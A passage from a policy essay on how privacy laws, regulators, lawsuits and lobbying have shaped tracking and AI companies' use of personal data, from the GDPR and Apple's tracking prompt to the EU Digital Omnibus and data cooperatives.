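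Websites had been adding trackers for over a decade and might have added many more without the law, so the rebound alone doesn't show that it failed. Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compares 294 publishers inside and outside the EU from May 2017 to December 2019. Tracking increased in both groups, but less in the EU. Miller and colleagues estimate that the law removed about four trackers per publisher, or 14.79%, which implies roughly 23 trackers instead of 27. The law mainly reduced trackers that collect and share personal data. Unlike Johnson and colleagues, they found little effect on advertising trackers.

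*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026), a more recent comparison, found a much larger gap when it loaded the same 525 popular sites from servers in ten countries. The sites made 50.5% fewer connections to trackers when the visitor appeared to be in Germany or Spain than in the eight countries outside the EU. On a sample of 36 sites, visitors in Germany who ignored the cookie banner encountered 48.5% fewer trackers. California and Australia, where companies may track people until they opt out, had the most tracking.

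Enforcement may explain part of the difference between the early and recent results. Regulators did not fine websites or their suppliers for unlawful cookies until the end of 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. By March 2026, European regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for using data without a sufficient legal basis. HEC Paris reports that trackers became less common after a €50 million fine against Google in 2019 but later rebounded. But countries differ in more than their privacy laws, and advertisers may simply pay more to reach someone in California.

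The number of trackers is a poor measure of how much data companies collect, because one Google tracker may gather more data than ten small ones. *An Empirical Inquiry into Surveillance Capitalism* (Bonfils, 2025) used records from people who had installed Ghostery, a browser extension that blocks trackers. Between May 2017 and March 2025, Google had trackers on an average of 98% of the most visited sites and 78% of the pages people loaded. The share of page loads with a Google tracker rose until 2020 and then fell, while Google's advertising revenue kept growing.

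Bonfils suggests that Google learned to earn more from less tracking. That is possible, but Google also sells ads beside its own search results, which don't require trackers on other companies' sites. The records come from volunteers and leave out pages without trackers, and Bonfils did not test the effect of any law. They do show that the largest tracker was still on the web after eight years of privacy legislation.

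### People who refuse and people who agree

*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) studied what happened when people could refuse tracking on travel websites. It used records from April to July 2018, supplied by an unnamed advertising company, to compare European countries covered by the GDPR with countries outside it. The study found that the law reduced the number of cookies the company saw by about 12.5%. Cookies are small files that let a company recognise a browser when it returns. The remaining visitors were 8% more trackable, meaning the company recognised more of them on later visits.

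One explanation is that privacy-conscious people used to delete their cookies, so the company mistook each of their visits for a new person, which added false entries to its records. Once these people could refuse tracking, they no longer appeared in the records.

Suppose five people click on an ad for walking boots and three buy a pair, but one buyer deletes cookies. The advertiser can't connect that sale to a click, so it sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If that buyer refuses tracking instead, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%, and will pay more for each remaining click. Aridor and colleagues found that advertisers did raise their bids. The company's revenue appeared to fall, but by too little to rule out chance.

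Here, the people who refuse make the people who agree easier to track, much as Ann's sale of her data exposed Ben in the earlier example of a data externality. This is further evidence that one person's consent affects others, although it comes from a single company in the first weeks of the law, when many websites did not yet comply.

### Did the law remove a third of Android apps?

Opponents of privacy rules often cite *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that about a third of available apps left when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate at which new ones appeared then fell by 47.2%. Using an economic model, it estimates that consumers lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. Apps also became less intrusive, though this partly continued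 an earlier trend.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had removed many apps for failing to meet newer technical standards, which it had announced in December 2017. The number of apps in its store fell by 116,654 in a single day, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop, although the GDPR applied to it too.

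The reply is convincing about the third of apps that left, but the law still burdened some developers. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. Some of those apps may have been useful, and others may have made money only by selling their users' data.

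### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, apps could track users unless they found the setting to turn it off. Early industry estimates of the share of people who agreed ranged from about 4% to at least 41%, depending on the apps and users they covered.

Apple's App Tracking Transparency prompt reduced one kind of tracking. When someone refuses, an app no longer receives the phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. But *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found about as much tracking code in the new versions as in the old ones. A few apps broke Apple's rules by computing a substitute identifier from other details of the phone.

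Advertisers lost some of their ability to see which ads led to sales. Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* describes a 2025 study by Aridor and others, in which the cost per sale that Meta could observe rose by about 73% for certain ad campaigns. Part of that increase may come from sales that Meta could no longer see. If a campaign sold 100 pairs of boots and Meta could observe only 58 of the sales, the measured cost per sale would rise by 72% even if the ads worked as well as before.

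Meta predicted in early 2022 that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion that year. Its advertising revenue fell from $114.9 billion in 2021 to $113.6 billion in 2022, then rose to $160.6 billion in 2024. Evidently a privacy setting can cost a company a lot without threatening its survival, and it is hard to argue that Meta's advertising business depended on the tracking it lost.

Apple sells ads too, and it gave itself a gentler prompt. *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026), a round-up of commentary, quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple put the button for refusing at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps and at the bottom of its own. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, fined Apple for abusing its dominant position after advertising associations complained. ZAW (2026), a German advertising association with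 an interest in the matter, puts the French fine at €150 million and a later Italian one at €98 million.

German regulators objected that Apple favoured its own apps, and Apple agreed in August 2026 to change its tracking prompt, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*. The changes include removing wording that might discourage people from agreeing. PPC Land reported that the case ended without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law, and that Apple still rejects the regulator's assessment. The redesigned prompt is due in five EU countries with iOS 27.2. Apps there will be able to ask again a year after someone refuses (Rijo, 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*).

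The regulators' complaint was fair, but they could have resolved it by requiring Apple to use the stricter prompt for its own ads too. Making it easier for other companies to get consent helps Apple's competitors more than it helps the hiker.

### Training on Europeans' posts and chats

Meta planned to start training AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024. It relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its interest outweighs the person's. After campaigners complained in several countries, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to wait.

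In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said AI developers could rely on legitimate interest in some circumstances. It also said regulators could order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. Meta went ahead with training AI on users' public posts in May 2025, with clearer notices and an easier form for objecting. A few days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused a consumer group's request for an emergency ban. The judges provisionally accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would work as well. They also noted that people could object or make their posts private.

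The complaints delayed the training by almost a year and made it easier for the hiker to refuse. But they did not change Meta's default, and Meta may still use a photograph of the hiker that a friend has posted. The Cologne ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it does not settle how European courts will treat such training.

Italy's data protection authority acted more forcefully against OpenAI, blocking ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, partly because OpenAI had no clear legal ground for training on personal data. The service returned four weeks later, after OpenAI had improved its privacy notices, added an age check and created a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training. In the same week, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that Italy's pressure also helped users in many other countries.

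The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period, and it appealed. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The four-week ban therefore achieved more than the fine, probably because OpenAI lost customers as soon as the ban took effect.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

The American company Clearview AI scrapes photographs of faces from the web and sells police a tool for identifying strangers. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that Clearview has not complied with the European fines and has no offices or assets in the EU that regulators could seize. Its database grew from about 3 billion pictures in early 2020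 to more than 30 billion by 2024, according to the Dutch regulator.

Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that British data protection law did not cover the company's work for foreign police. In October 2025 a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back.

Clearview has found it harder to ignore courts in its own country. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups, it agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. The groups had brought the case under an Illinois law that lets people sue companies for collecting their face prints without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a similar case under that law and shut down its facial recognition later in 2021.

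A separate settlement shows how payment can work against privacy. Clearview could not afford to compensate everyone whose face it had collected, so the people who sued accepted a 23% stake, which their lawyers valued at about $52 million. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025 over objections from 22 states and Washington, D.C. The deal doesn't stop Clearview from scraping faces, and the people whose faces it took will gain if the company grows, much as they would under a data dividend.

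### Orders to delete a model

A fine may cost a company less than it earned from the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes gone further and made companies delete the models they trained on data they should not have used.

Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever, used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required it to delete photographs from closed accounts and any models it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms it had built with data from children who used its weight-loss app. In 2023, the FTC banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and ordered it to delete the pictures it had collected and any models built from them.

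Deleting a model destroys what it learned as well as the data, which an ordinary privacy right can't do. It also removes the product that made the unlawful data valuable.

However, these orders concerned fairly small or specialised systems. Everalbum had already closed its app and changed its name to Paravision, and said that its newest model didn't use its customers' photographs. An order to delete the model behind ChatGPT would disrupt hundreds of millions of users, so a regulator might hesitate to issue one. Deletion is therefore a more credible threat before a model becomes popular.

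### Anthropic pays for pirated books

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, though the settlement covers only about 480,000 of them. That is about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.

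Buying the same books at $20 a copy would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million. It agreed to pay about 150 times that in the settlement, which gives other developers a strong reason to avoid pirate libraries. But the company had just raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, more than 120 times the settlement, and did not have to delete any models.

The settlement doesn't set a price for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled that June that training on the books was lawful "fair use" under American copyright law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He also allowed Anthropic to scan millions of printed books that it had bought and cut from their bindings. If other courts agree, a developer may need to buy only one copy of a book, and if that copy is second-hand, the author gets nothing extra. Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court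 suggested that training could be unlawful when the resulting AI output floods the market for the original works.

The hiker would have got nothing from this settlement even if Anthropic had also copied the photographs. The settlement covered only published books that had a standard identification number and a copyright registered in time. People own the copyright in the photographs they take, but they rarely register it, and no publisher will sue on their behalf.

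### What usually follows a reported harm

Large settlements and bans attract attention because they are unusual. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of AI harms:

| What happened afterwards | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| The organisation or person responsible made a statement | 51.04% |
| Someone investigated | 33.68% |
| Someone removed content or recalled a product | 11.42% |
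| Developers changed the system's design | 10.57% |
| Someone received compensation | 6.13% |
| Someone withdrew a product, feature or dataset | 4.43% |

One incident can appear in several rows. The incidents include car crashes and deepfakes as well as misuse of data, and some were caused by ordinary users, who had no product to withdraw. A language model sorted the full set and agreed with human reviewers about the actions 87% of the time, so a figure as small as 4.43% is only a rough guide. News reports may also miss quiet changes inside companies. Still, the gap between statements and remedies is too wide to be due to these problems alone.

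Pi and colleagues looked more closely at 43 disputes over AI and found that victories were often partial or reversible. The cases show that people who obtain a promise usually have to keep up the pressure until the organisation acts on it. Because the researchers chose well-documented disputes, their findings can't show how often challengers win.

*The Hypocrisy of Data Governance* (Shafiq, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies boast to advertisers and customers about how well they manage data, then call the same control difficult or impossible when someone demands accountability. For example, some companies identify children to personalise ads and recommendations, but deny that they can recognise children when doing so would bring extra legal duties. Others say they can't tell whether their tracking tools have collected protected health information, although standard techniques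 could classify it.

Despite these examples, some such excuses are true. For instance, removing one person's photographs from a trained model is difficult, which is a good reason for regulators to act before training starts.

### Volume, price, access and paperwork

| What changed | Clearest examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Volume of data taken** | The GDPR and Apple's prompt | Tracking continues, and the largest companies remain |
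| **Price paid** | The Anthropic and Facebook settlements | Only people with a right they could enforce in court got paid |
| **Who may take or use data** | Clearview's 2022 settlement, the Rite Aid ban and deletion orders | Each covers one company |
| **Mostly the paperwork** | Notices and objection forms for Meta's AI training | The default stayed the same |

Supporters of reform can fairly claim that rules change how profit-seeking companies behave. The same websites use about half as many trackers for visitors in Germany and Spain as for visitors outside the EU, and their owners still run them for profit. The rules that worked best changed a default or removed a product. Supporters can't claim that notices and forms have done much, or that the GDPR has stopped AI developers from training on personal data.

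None of these reforms ended scraping or behavioural tracking, and websites kept tracking people more heavily wherever the law allowed it, as critics of capitalism would expect if profit drives the practice. Clearview's unpaid fines are weaker evidence for this view than they may seem, because they failed when European regulators could not reach the company. American courts did force it to give up most of its private customers.

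Zuboff can argue that most of these measures only limit how much companies take, as she warned. The payments fit particularly well with Kapczynski's view that law gives companies their power, because registered authors and people in Illinois had rights that the hiker lacks. Economists who see a market failure can point to the size of the penalties. Anthropic's settlement made piracy far more expensive than buying the books, whereas Clearview's unpaid fines cost it nothing.

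None of the studies settles whether companies replaced the data they lost with other kinds of data, which is the main prediction of the root-cause view. The apps that made substitute identifiers did this, but Kollnig and colleagues found only a few. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and add up what companies collect from their phones, browsers and chatbot conversations.

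## Whether reforms survive business pressure

Critics of capitalism also argue that incremental reforms won't last, even when they work. A law that reduces data collection gives companies a reason to get rid of it and leaves them rich enough to try, while governments still need their investment. These critics therefore expect governments to eventually repeal the law, weaken it or stop enforcing it.

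Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue in *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025) that companies get much of what they want before a law passes, because policymakers have accepted the claim that "regulation stifles innovation". They add that large firms can treat fines as a minor operating cost, and recommend penalties such as suspending a system or barring its maker from public contracts. Italy's experience with ChatGPT supports their view of penalties, because a four-week block achieved more than the later fine.

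### Lobbying and the fear of losing investment

Technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, published these figures in October 2025. They also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament. Meta spent the most, about €10 million, which is less than the profit it made every two hours in 2024.

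In the United States, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. But AI companies don't all want light regulation, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger rules. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, because a company may spend most when it expects to lose.

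Companies would have power over governments even if they never lobbied. *The Market as Prison*, a 1982 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, explains why. Suppose a government plans to forbid AI training on people's posts, and a company decides that its next data centre would be more profitable abroad. Builders lose work, tax revenue falls, and voters blame the government. Lindblom called this kind of reaction a "punishing recoil". Managers can cause it without conspiring, just by doing their ordinary jobs. Ministers can see it coming, so they may drop the plan before anyone lobbies against it. Political scientists call this the structural power of business.

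How much a company's threat to leave matters depends on what it can take elsewhere. Meta can build a data centre in Texas instead of Spain, but to show ads to Spaniards, it has to follow the rules on their data. Governments should therefore find it easier to regulate data than to tax profits. But companies can still withhold products. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but not in the EU until March 2025, and blamed European regulation for the delay.

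### Europe reopens its privacy law

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, is a good test of the argument because it would amend a privacy law that already limits what companies do. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and expected it to save about €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

A law amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since July 2026. The Commission had proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). The final law moved the main deadline for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so legislators postponed the rules before any company had to follow them. But the law also bans AI systems that undress people in photographs,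 as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

The part on personal data is still a proposal. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position. The most disputed article, 88bis, would let developers use personal data to build and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without asking for consent.

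The EU's data protection regulators note in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that companies already often rely on legitimate interest to scrape data for AI training. A company has to show that its interest is legitimate, that it needs the personal data, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its interest. If the hiker complained today that Meta had trained on a photograph, Meta would have to satisfy the regulator on all three points. The new article would largely settle the first point in Meta's favour and leave the other two open.

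*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes some safeguards in the Council's text. Whatever legal ground they relied on, developers would have to take protective measures and respect people's right to object. The exception for sensitive data, such as health records, would cover only traces that developers had not set out to collect. Developers would have to delete any such traces they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers.

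The Commission's version offered "an unconditional right to object", according to LexBlog (2025). The Council's version instead refers to the existing right, which a company can override if it has compelling grounds.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the article would change. Two German lawyers, Daniel Sens and Hendrik Sievers, concluded that the Commission's version essentially confirms the rules that already apply, according to Beck's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in *Beyond Simplification* (2026) that regulators could read a special article on AI as a presumption that training is lawful. It also doubts that people can use a right to object when they don't know whether a developer has their data.

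The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the Council's decision "digital expropriation". In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems said that governments had agreed "to take our data and feed it to AI companies for free". The group objects that the article would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, as well as decades-old chats and posts. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because few European firms have as much data or money. It also dismisses the safeguards, since people would have those rights even if the article didn't mention them.

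The group exaggerates when it says such uses would automatically be lawful, because companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. But restating a right people already have is, as the group says, a small concession. The article would also give companies certainty. Campaigners delayed Meta's AI training by almost a year partly because nobody knew whether legitimate interest covered it, and such a delay would be harder to repeat.

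### Why the governments changed their minds

Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister speaking for the Council's presidency, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A legal guide from Chambers cites lost investment and trade relations with the United States as a major reason for the EU's review. Lindblom would expect governments to loosen a law if they feared losing investment. They may be mistaken about the benefits. The technologist Robin Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that businesses invest more where they can trust the rules.

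The governments had opposed the article in April. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had gone further than Europe's data protection authorities, who were willing to accept it with safeguards. The governments' opposition lasted about six months. In July, Ireland took over from Cyprus as chair of the Council's talks. Most of the American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, as noyb points out, and ten companies pay more than half of the country's corporation tax. Ireland's dependence on them may have influenced its drafts, but a chair can't pass a text without other governments' support.

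Lobbying is easier to see in the part on cookies. The Commission wanted to require websites to obey a signal from the browser, so that people could refuse tracking once instead of on every site. Apple's prompt had already given advertisers good reason to worry. The Council dropped this requirement after intensive lobbying, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*. Germany and France had warned that the signal might harm the European economy. Under the Council's text, websites would instead have to let visitors refuse with one click and then wait four months before asking again.

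Companies didn't get everything they wanted. The Commission had also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, which could have exempted some records from the GDPR when the company holding them couldn't identify the people concerned. Member states opposed this from February, with support from the data protection authorities, and the Council kept the existing definition. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complained that the package had moved in completely the wrong direction. But the Council brought back part of the proposal in another article. If a company replaced names with codes, the records would not count as personal data for a recipient who couldn't work out whose they were.

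Organised opponents may also have influenced the text. In September ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions, condemned a leaked draft for dropping several of the Commission's safeguards, including the right to object. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that by early October the presidency had added a reference to that right, for which several governments had campaigned. Some people who work in business also have doubts. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in a survey of 114 compliance professionals in Irish finance, 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

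The European Parliament doesn't expect to agree on its position until February 2027, and it can't negotiate with the Council before then. Its members have proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Ströbele Romero reports that lead negotiator Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while her conservative counterpart, Aura Salla, wants "a real deregulation agenda". The GDPR has lasted more than eight years, but its rules on AI may not survive the next year.

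### Washington against the states

In the United States, many limits on data and AI come from the states, and AI companies generally prefer a single federal standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the measure.

President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. The president can't repeal a state law by order, so he needs Congress or the courts. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which probably makes a broad override on Trump's terms less likely.

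Companies are also challenging reforms in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, much as Kapczynski predicted companies would. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Privacy bills in Congress have run into the same dispute. A bipartisan bill stalled in 2022, partly because California politicians feared it would replace their state's law with a weaker one.

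Some American reforms have been repealed or weakened. In 2016 federal regulators required internet providers to get customers' permission before selling their browsing histories. Congress repealed the requirement in 2017, before it took effect. Illinois still has its face-print law, but in 2024 its legislators sharply limited the damages people can claim. The change followed a court ruling that the restaurant chain White Castle estimated could cost it more than $17 billion.

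In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, and lose more often when the public is watching. This fits the Senate's 99 to 1 vote and the cookie rules that the Council changed with little public attention. The 2017 repeal fits less well, because it passed despite an outcry.

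### Reforms that lasted

If rich companies and nervous governments always defeated reform, some famous laws should have disappeared long ago.

The US Supreme Court struck down federal child labour laws in 1918 and 1922, and a state that acted alone risked losing its textile mills to a neighbour. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set limits across the country. By then machines did some of the work that children had done, and millions of unemployed adults wanted the remaining jobs. Trade unions supported the law partly because children's low pay pulled down adults' wages. The federal limits have lasted for more than 80 years, although some states have loosened their own. In 2023, for example, Arkansas stopped requiring work permits for children under 16.

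Refiners added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to make engines run smoothly. The United States began to restrict it in the 1970s, when new cars needed catalytic converters to meet pollution rules and lead ruined the converters. Carmakers therefore had a reason to want unleaded petrol, even if the lead industry opposed it. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits in 1982 but tightened them instead, after researchers had shown that the amount of lead in people's blood closely followed the amount in petrol. The average blood lead level in Americans fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

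Producers of lead additives for petrol kept selling them abroad. Innospec's British arm pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying its additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals depended even more on business. DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs in fridges and spray cans, opposed limits for years. It changed its position in 1986, when it expected that it could sell substitutes. The next year, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a producer gained little by moving to one of them. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to reduce those too.

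These three cases can't show how often reforms last, because they are famous for lasting. But they disprove the claim that no reform can last if it costs a powerful industry money. A critic of capitalism can point out that none of these reforms threatened profit itself, since mill owners, refiners and DuPont all found other ways to make money. Most privacy laws, however, don't threaten it either.

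### What AI data rules have in common with them

Each of these reforms had affordable substitutes, organised supporters and rules that bound competitors. Limits on AI's data practices have some of these advantages, but not all:

| Practice | Affordable substitute | Organised supporters of limits | Rules that bind competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavioural tracking** | Ads that match the page | Privacy groups and makers of blockers | In the EU, with gaps in enforcement |
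| **Scraping** | None yet for a general chatbot | Authors, publishers and record labels | Few, and they differ by country |
| **Training on chats** | Chats from volunteers | Privacy groups | In the EU, but companies may still train by default |
| **Low-paid labelling** | Better pay, at a higher cost | Labellers' groups and some unions | Only national labour laws |

Tracking seems most comparable to leaded petrol. A company that sells ads based on the page's content would gain from a ban on tracking, as DuPont gained from the ban on CFCs. Under the Council's text, websites wouldn't need consent to measure how well these ads work.

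Scraping is harder to replace. The EDPB suggests developers consider synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data. But the models that generate synthetic text are usually trained on scraped pages, so using synthetic data may only move the scraping to an earlier stage. Authors and record labels are organised, but mainly to get paid for their own work.

A country can bind foreign developers by controlling who sells to its residents. The EU could keep a chatbot off its market no matter where it was trained, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Governments did not fear falling behind in spray cans when they agreed to the Protocol, but they may be afraid to restrict AI this way because they see it as a race with the United States or China.

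The harm from lead and CFCs was also easier to measure than the harm from data practices. Doctors could find lead in a child's blood, and satellites could map the hole in the ozone layer. If the police detain Ben, he may never learn that Adam's photograph was the reason. People can find out some of what companies know about them by requesting their own data, and Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work (Turki, 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus*). But the Council wants to make it easier for companies to refuse requests that they consider unfounded or excessive.

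## Public, cooperative and bargained alternatives

An Uber driver who requests personal data from the company learns about one driver's trips. A thousand drivers who pool their data can check whether Uber has cut everyone's pay. The British non-profit Worker Info Exchange helps drivers do this so that they can bargain with the company. Uber stays in private hands under this arrangement, but other proposals would change who builds AI or who owns it. The table starts with the one closest to the present system:

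| Alternative | Who owns the data | Who decides how AI uses it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective bargaining** | The people who produce it | Their representative and the AI company, by contract | The AI company |
| **Data cooperative or trust** | Members, or trustees acting for them | Members' votes, or the trustees | Members, donors or researchers |
| **Public AI** | Authors and websites, as now | Public researchers, within the law | Taxpayers |
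| **AI commons** | Everyone who shares it | Contributors, workers and communities | Mostly taxpayers |
| **Social ownership** | The public | Elected bodies | The public |

### Bargaining as a group

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, note that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because anyone can copy it almost for free. Copyright, secrecy and the difficulty of drawing useful conclusions from large amounts of text have held the price up. AI removes much of that difficulty, and it can extract facts and ideas that copyright doesn't protect. Vincent and colleagues expect most of the benefit to go to the companies with the most money to exploit those facts and ideas.

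Under one proposal, journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users would hand control of their data to organisations they trust. Each organisation would withhold the data until an AI company agreed to terms, such as payment, reports on how the company uses the data, or limits on what it builds. The organisation would also have to stop the company from scraping the same material for free, because otherwise the company would have no reason to negotiate.

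Carol and Dan, from the earlier example of a data market, each valued their privacy at 10 but sold for 2, because each expected the other to sell. If one representative bargains for both, they can refuse any offer below 20. But if Erin resembles Carol and Dan, so that her data also reveals 80% of theirs, and she sells, Carol and Dan again have privacy worth only 2 each to protect, and their representative has little left to withhold. The group therefore needs to include most of the people whose data could replace its members' data.

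Erin has a good reason to stay outside the group. While Carol and Dan hold out, she is the only seller, so the platform will pay more for her data, and she owes the group nothing. If everyone would rather be in her position, the group never forms. Vincent and colleagues mention this free-rider problem only in a footnote, which is a serious gap. Their suggestion of building on existing unions and professions partly addresses the problem, because unions and professions already have members and rules.

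Collective bargaining has given film and television writers and actors some control over how studios use AI. In 2023, about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, during which the union forbade them to work for the studios. Under the resulting agreement, studios can't make writers use AI and must tell them if any material they are given came from AI. The actors' union also went on strike that year and won a rule that studios must get a performer's consent to make a digital replica and pay for using it.

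These agreements control what studios do with AI, but they do much less to limit what AI developers take for training. The writers only reserved the right to object to training on their work. American labour law also protects union bargaining from antitrust claims, a protection most people lack. Freelance photographers who agreed on a price for their pictures, for example, might face such a claim. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to declare that groups may bargain over data without breaking antitrust law.

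Publishers have mostly negotiated alone, as News Corp did in its 2024 agreement with OpenAI, which was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Songwriters have gone further towards a collective deal. In September 2025 Stim, which represents Swedish songwriters, launched a licence under which AI companies pay to train on its members' music.

The seller may not be the person who produced the data. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts, while the people who wrote them get nothing. A strike by Reddit's users could withhold only new posts, because developers already have copies of the old ones.

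### Cooperatives and trusts

In a data cooperative, members own the organisation and vote on how it uses their data. In a data trust, trustees control the data and must use it for agreed purposes.

One kind of data cooperative has lasted for more than a century. American dairy farmers began forming local associations in the early 1900s to measure how much milk each cow gave. Farmers pay for the testing, and the pooled records now help them choose which bulls to breed from. They probably keep contributing because they get something useful back. But these records are about cows, which have no privacy to lose, and the hiker would get much less from a pool of chat logs.

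UK Biobank is closer to the hiker's case. The charity recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and collected their genetic and health data for research. It owns the database and decides which researchers may use it. Participants can withdraw but have no vote. The government and medical charities provide much of the funding. UK Biobank has supported a great deal of research, but in 2023 the *Observer* reported that it had shared data with insurance-sector firms after assuring volunteers that insurers wouldn't get it. The charity replied that it had shared only data without names, for health research. The dispute shows how much volunteers depend on the trustees to interpret the charity's promises.

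A data trust planned for Toronto failed before it held any data. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an independent trust to control the data that sensors would collect in a new waterfront district. The privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser because the plan would not have required other companies in the district to remove identifying details. Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust in 2019. In 2020 it cancelled the whole project, citing economic uncertainty. Residents had little reason to defend the trust because a company that wanted the data had designed it.

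### Apertus, a public model

Researchers at two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the AI model Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. They published the model, its code and the tools for rebuilding its training data, whereas the leading commercial developers keep their training data secret.

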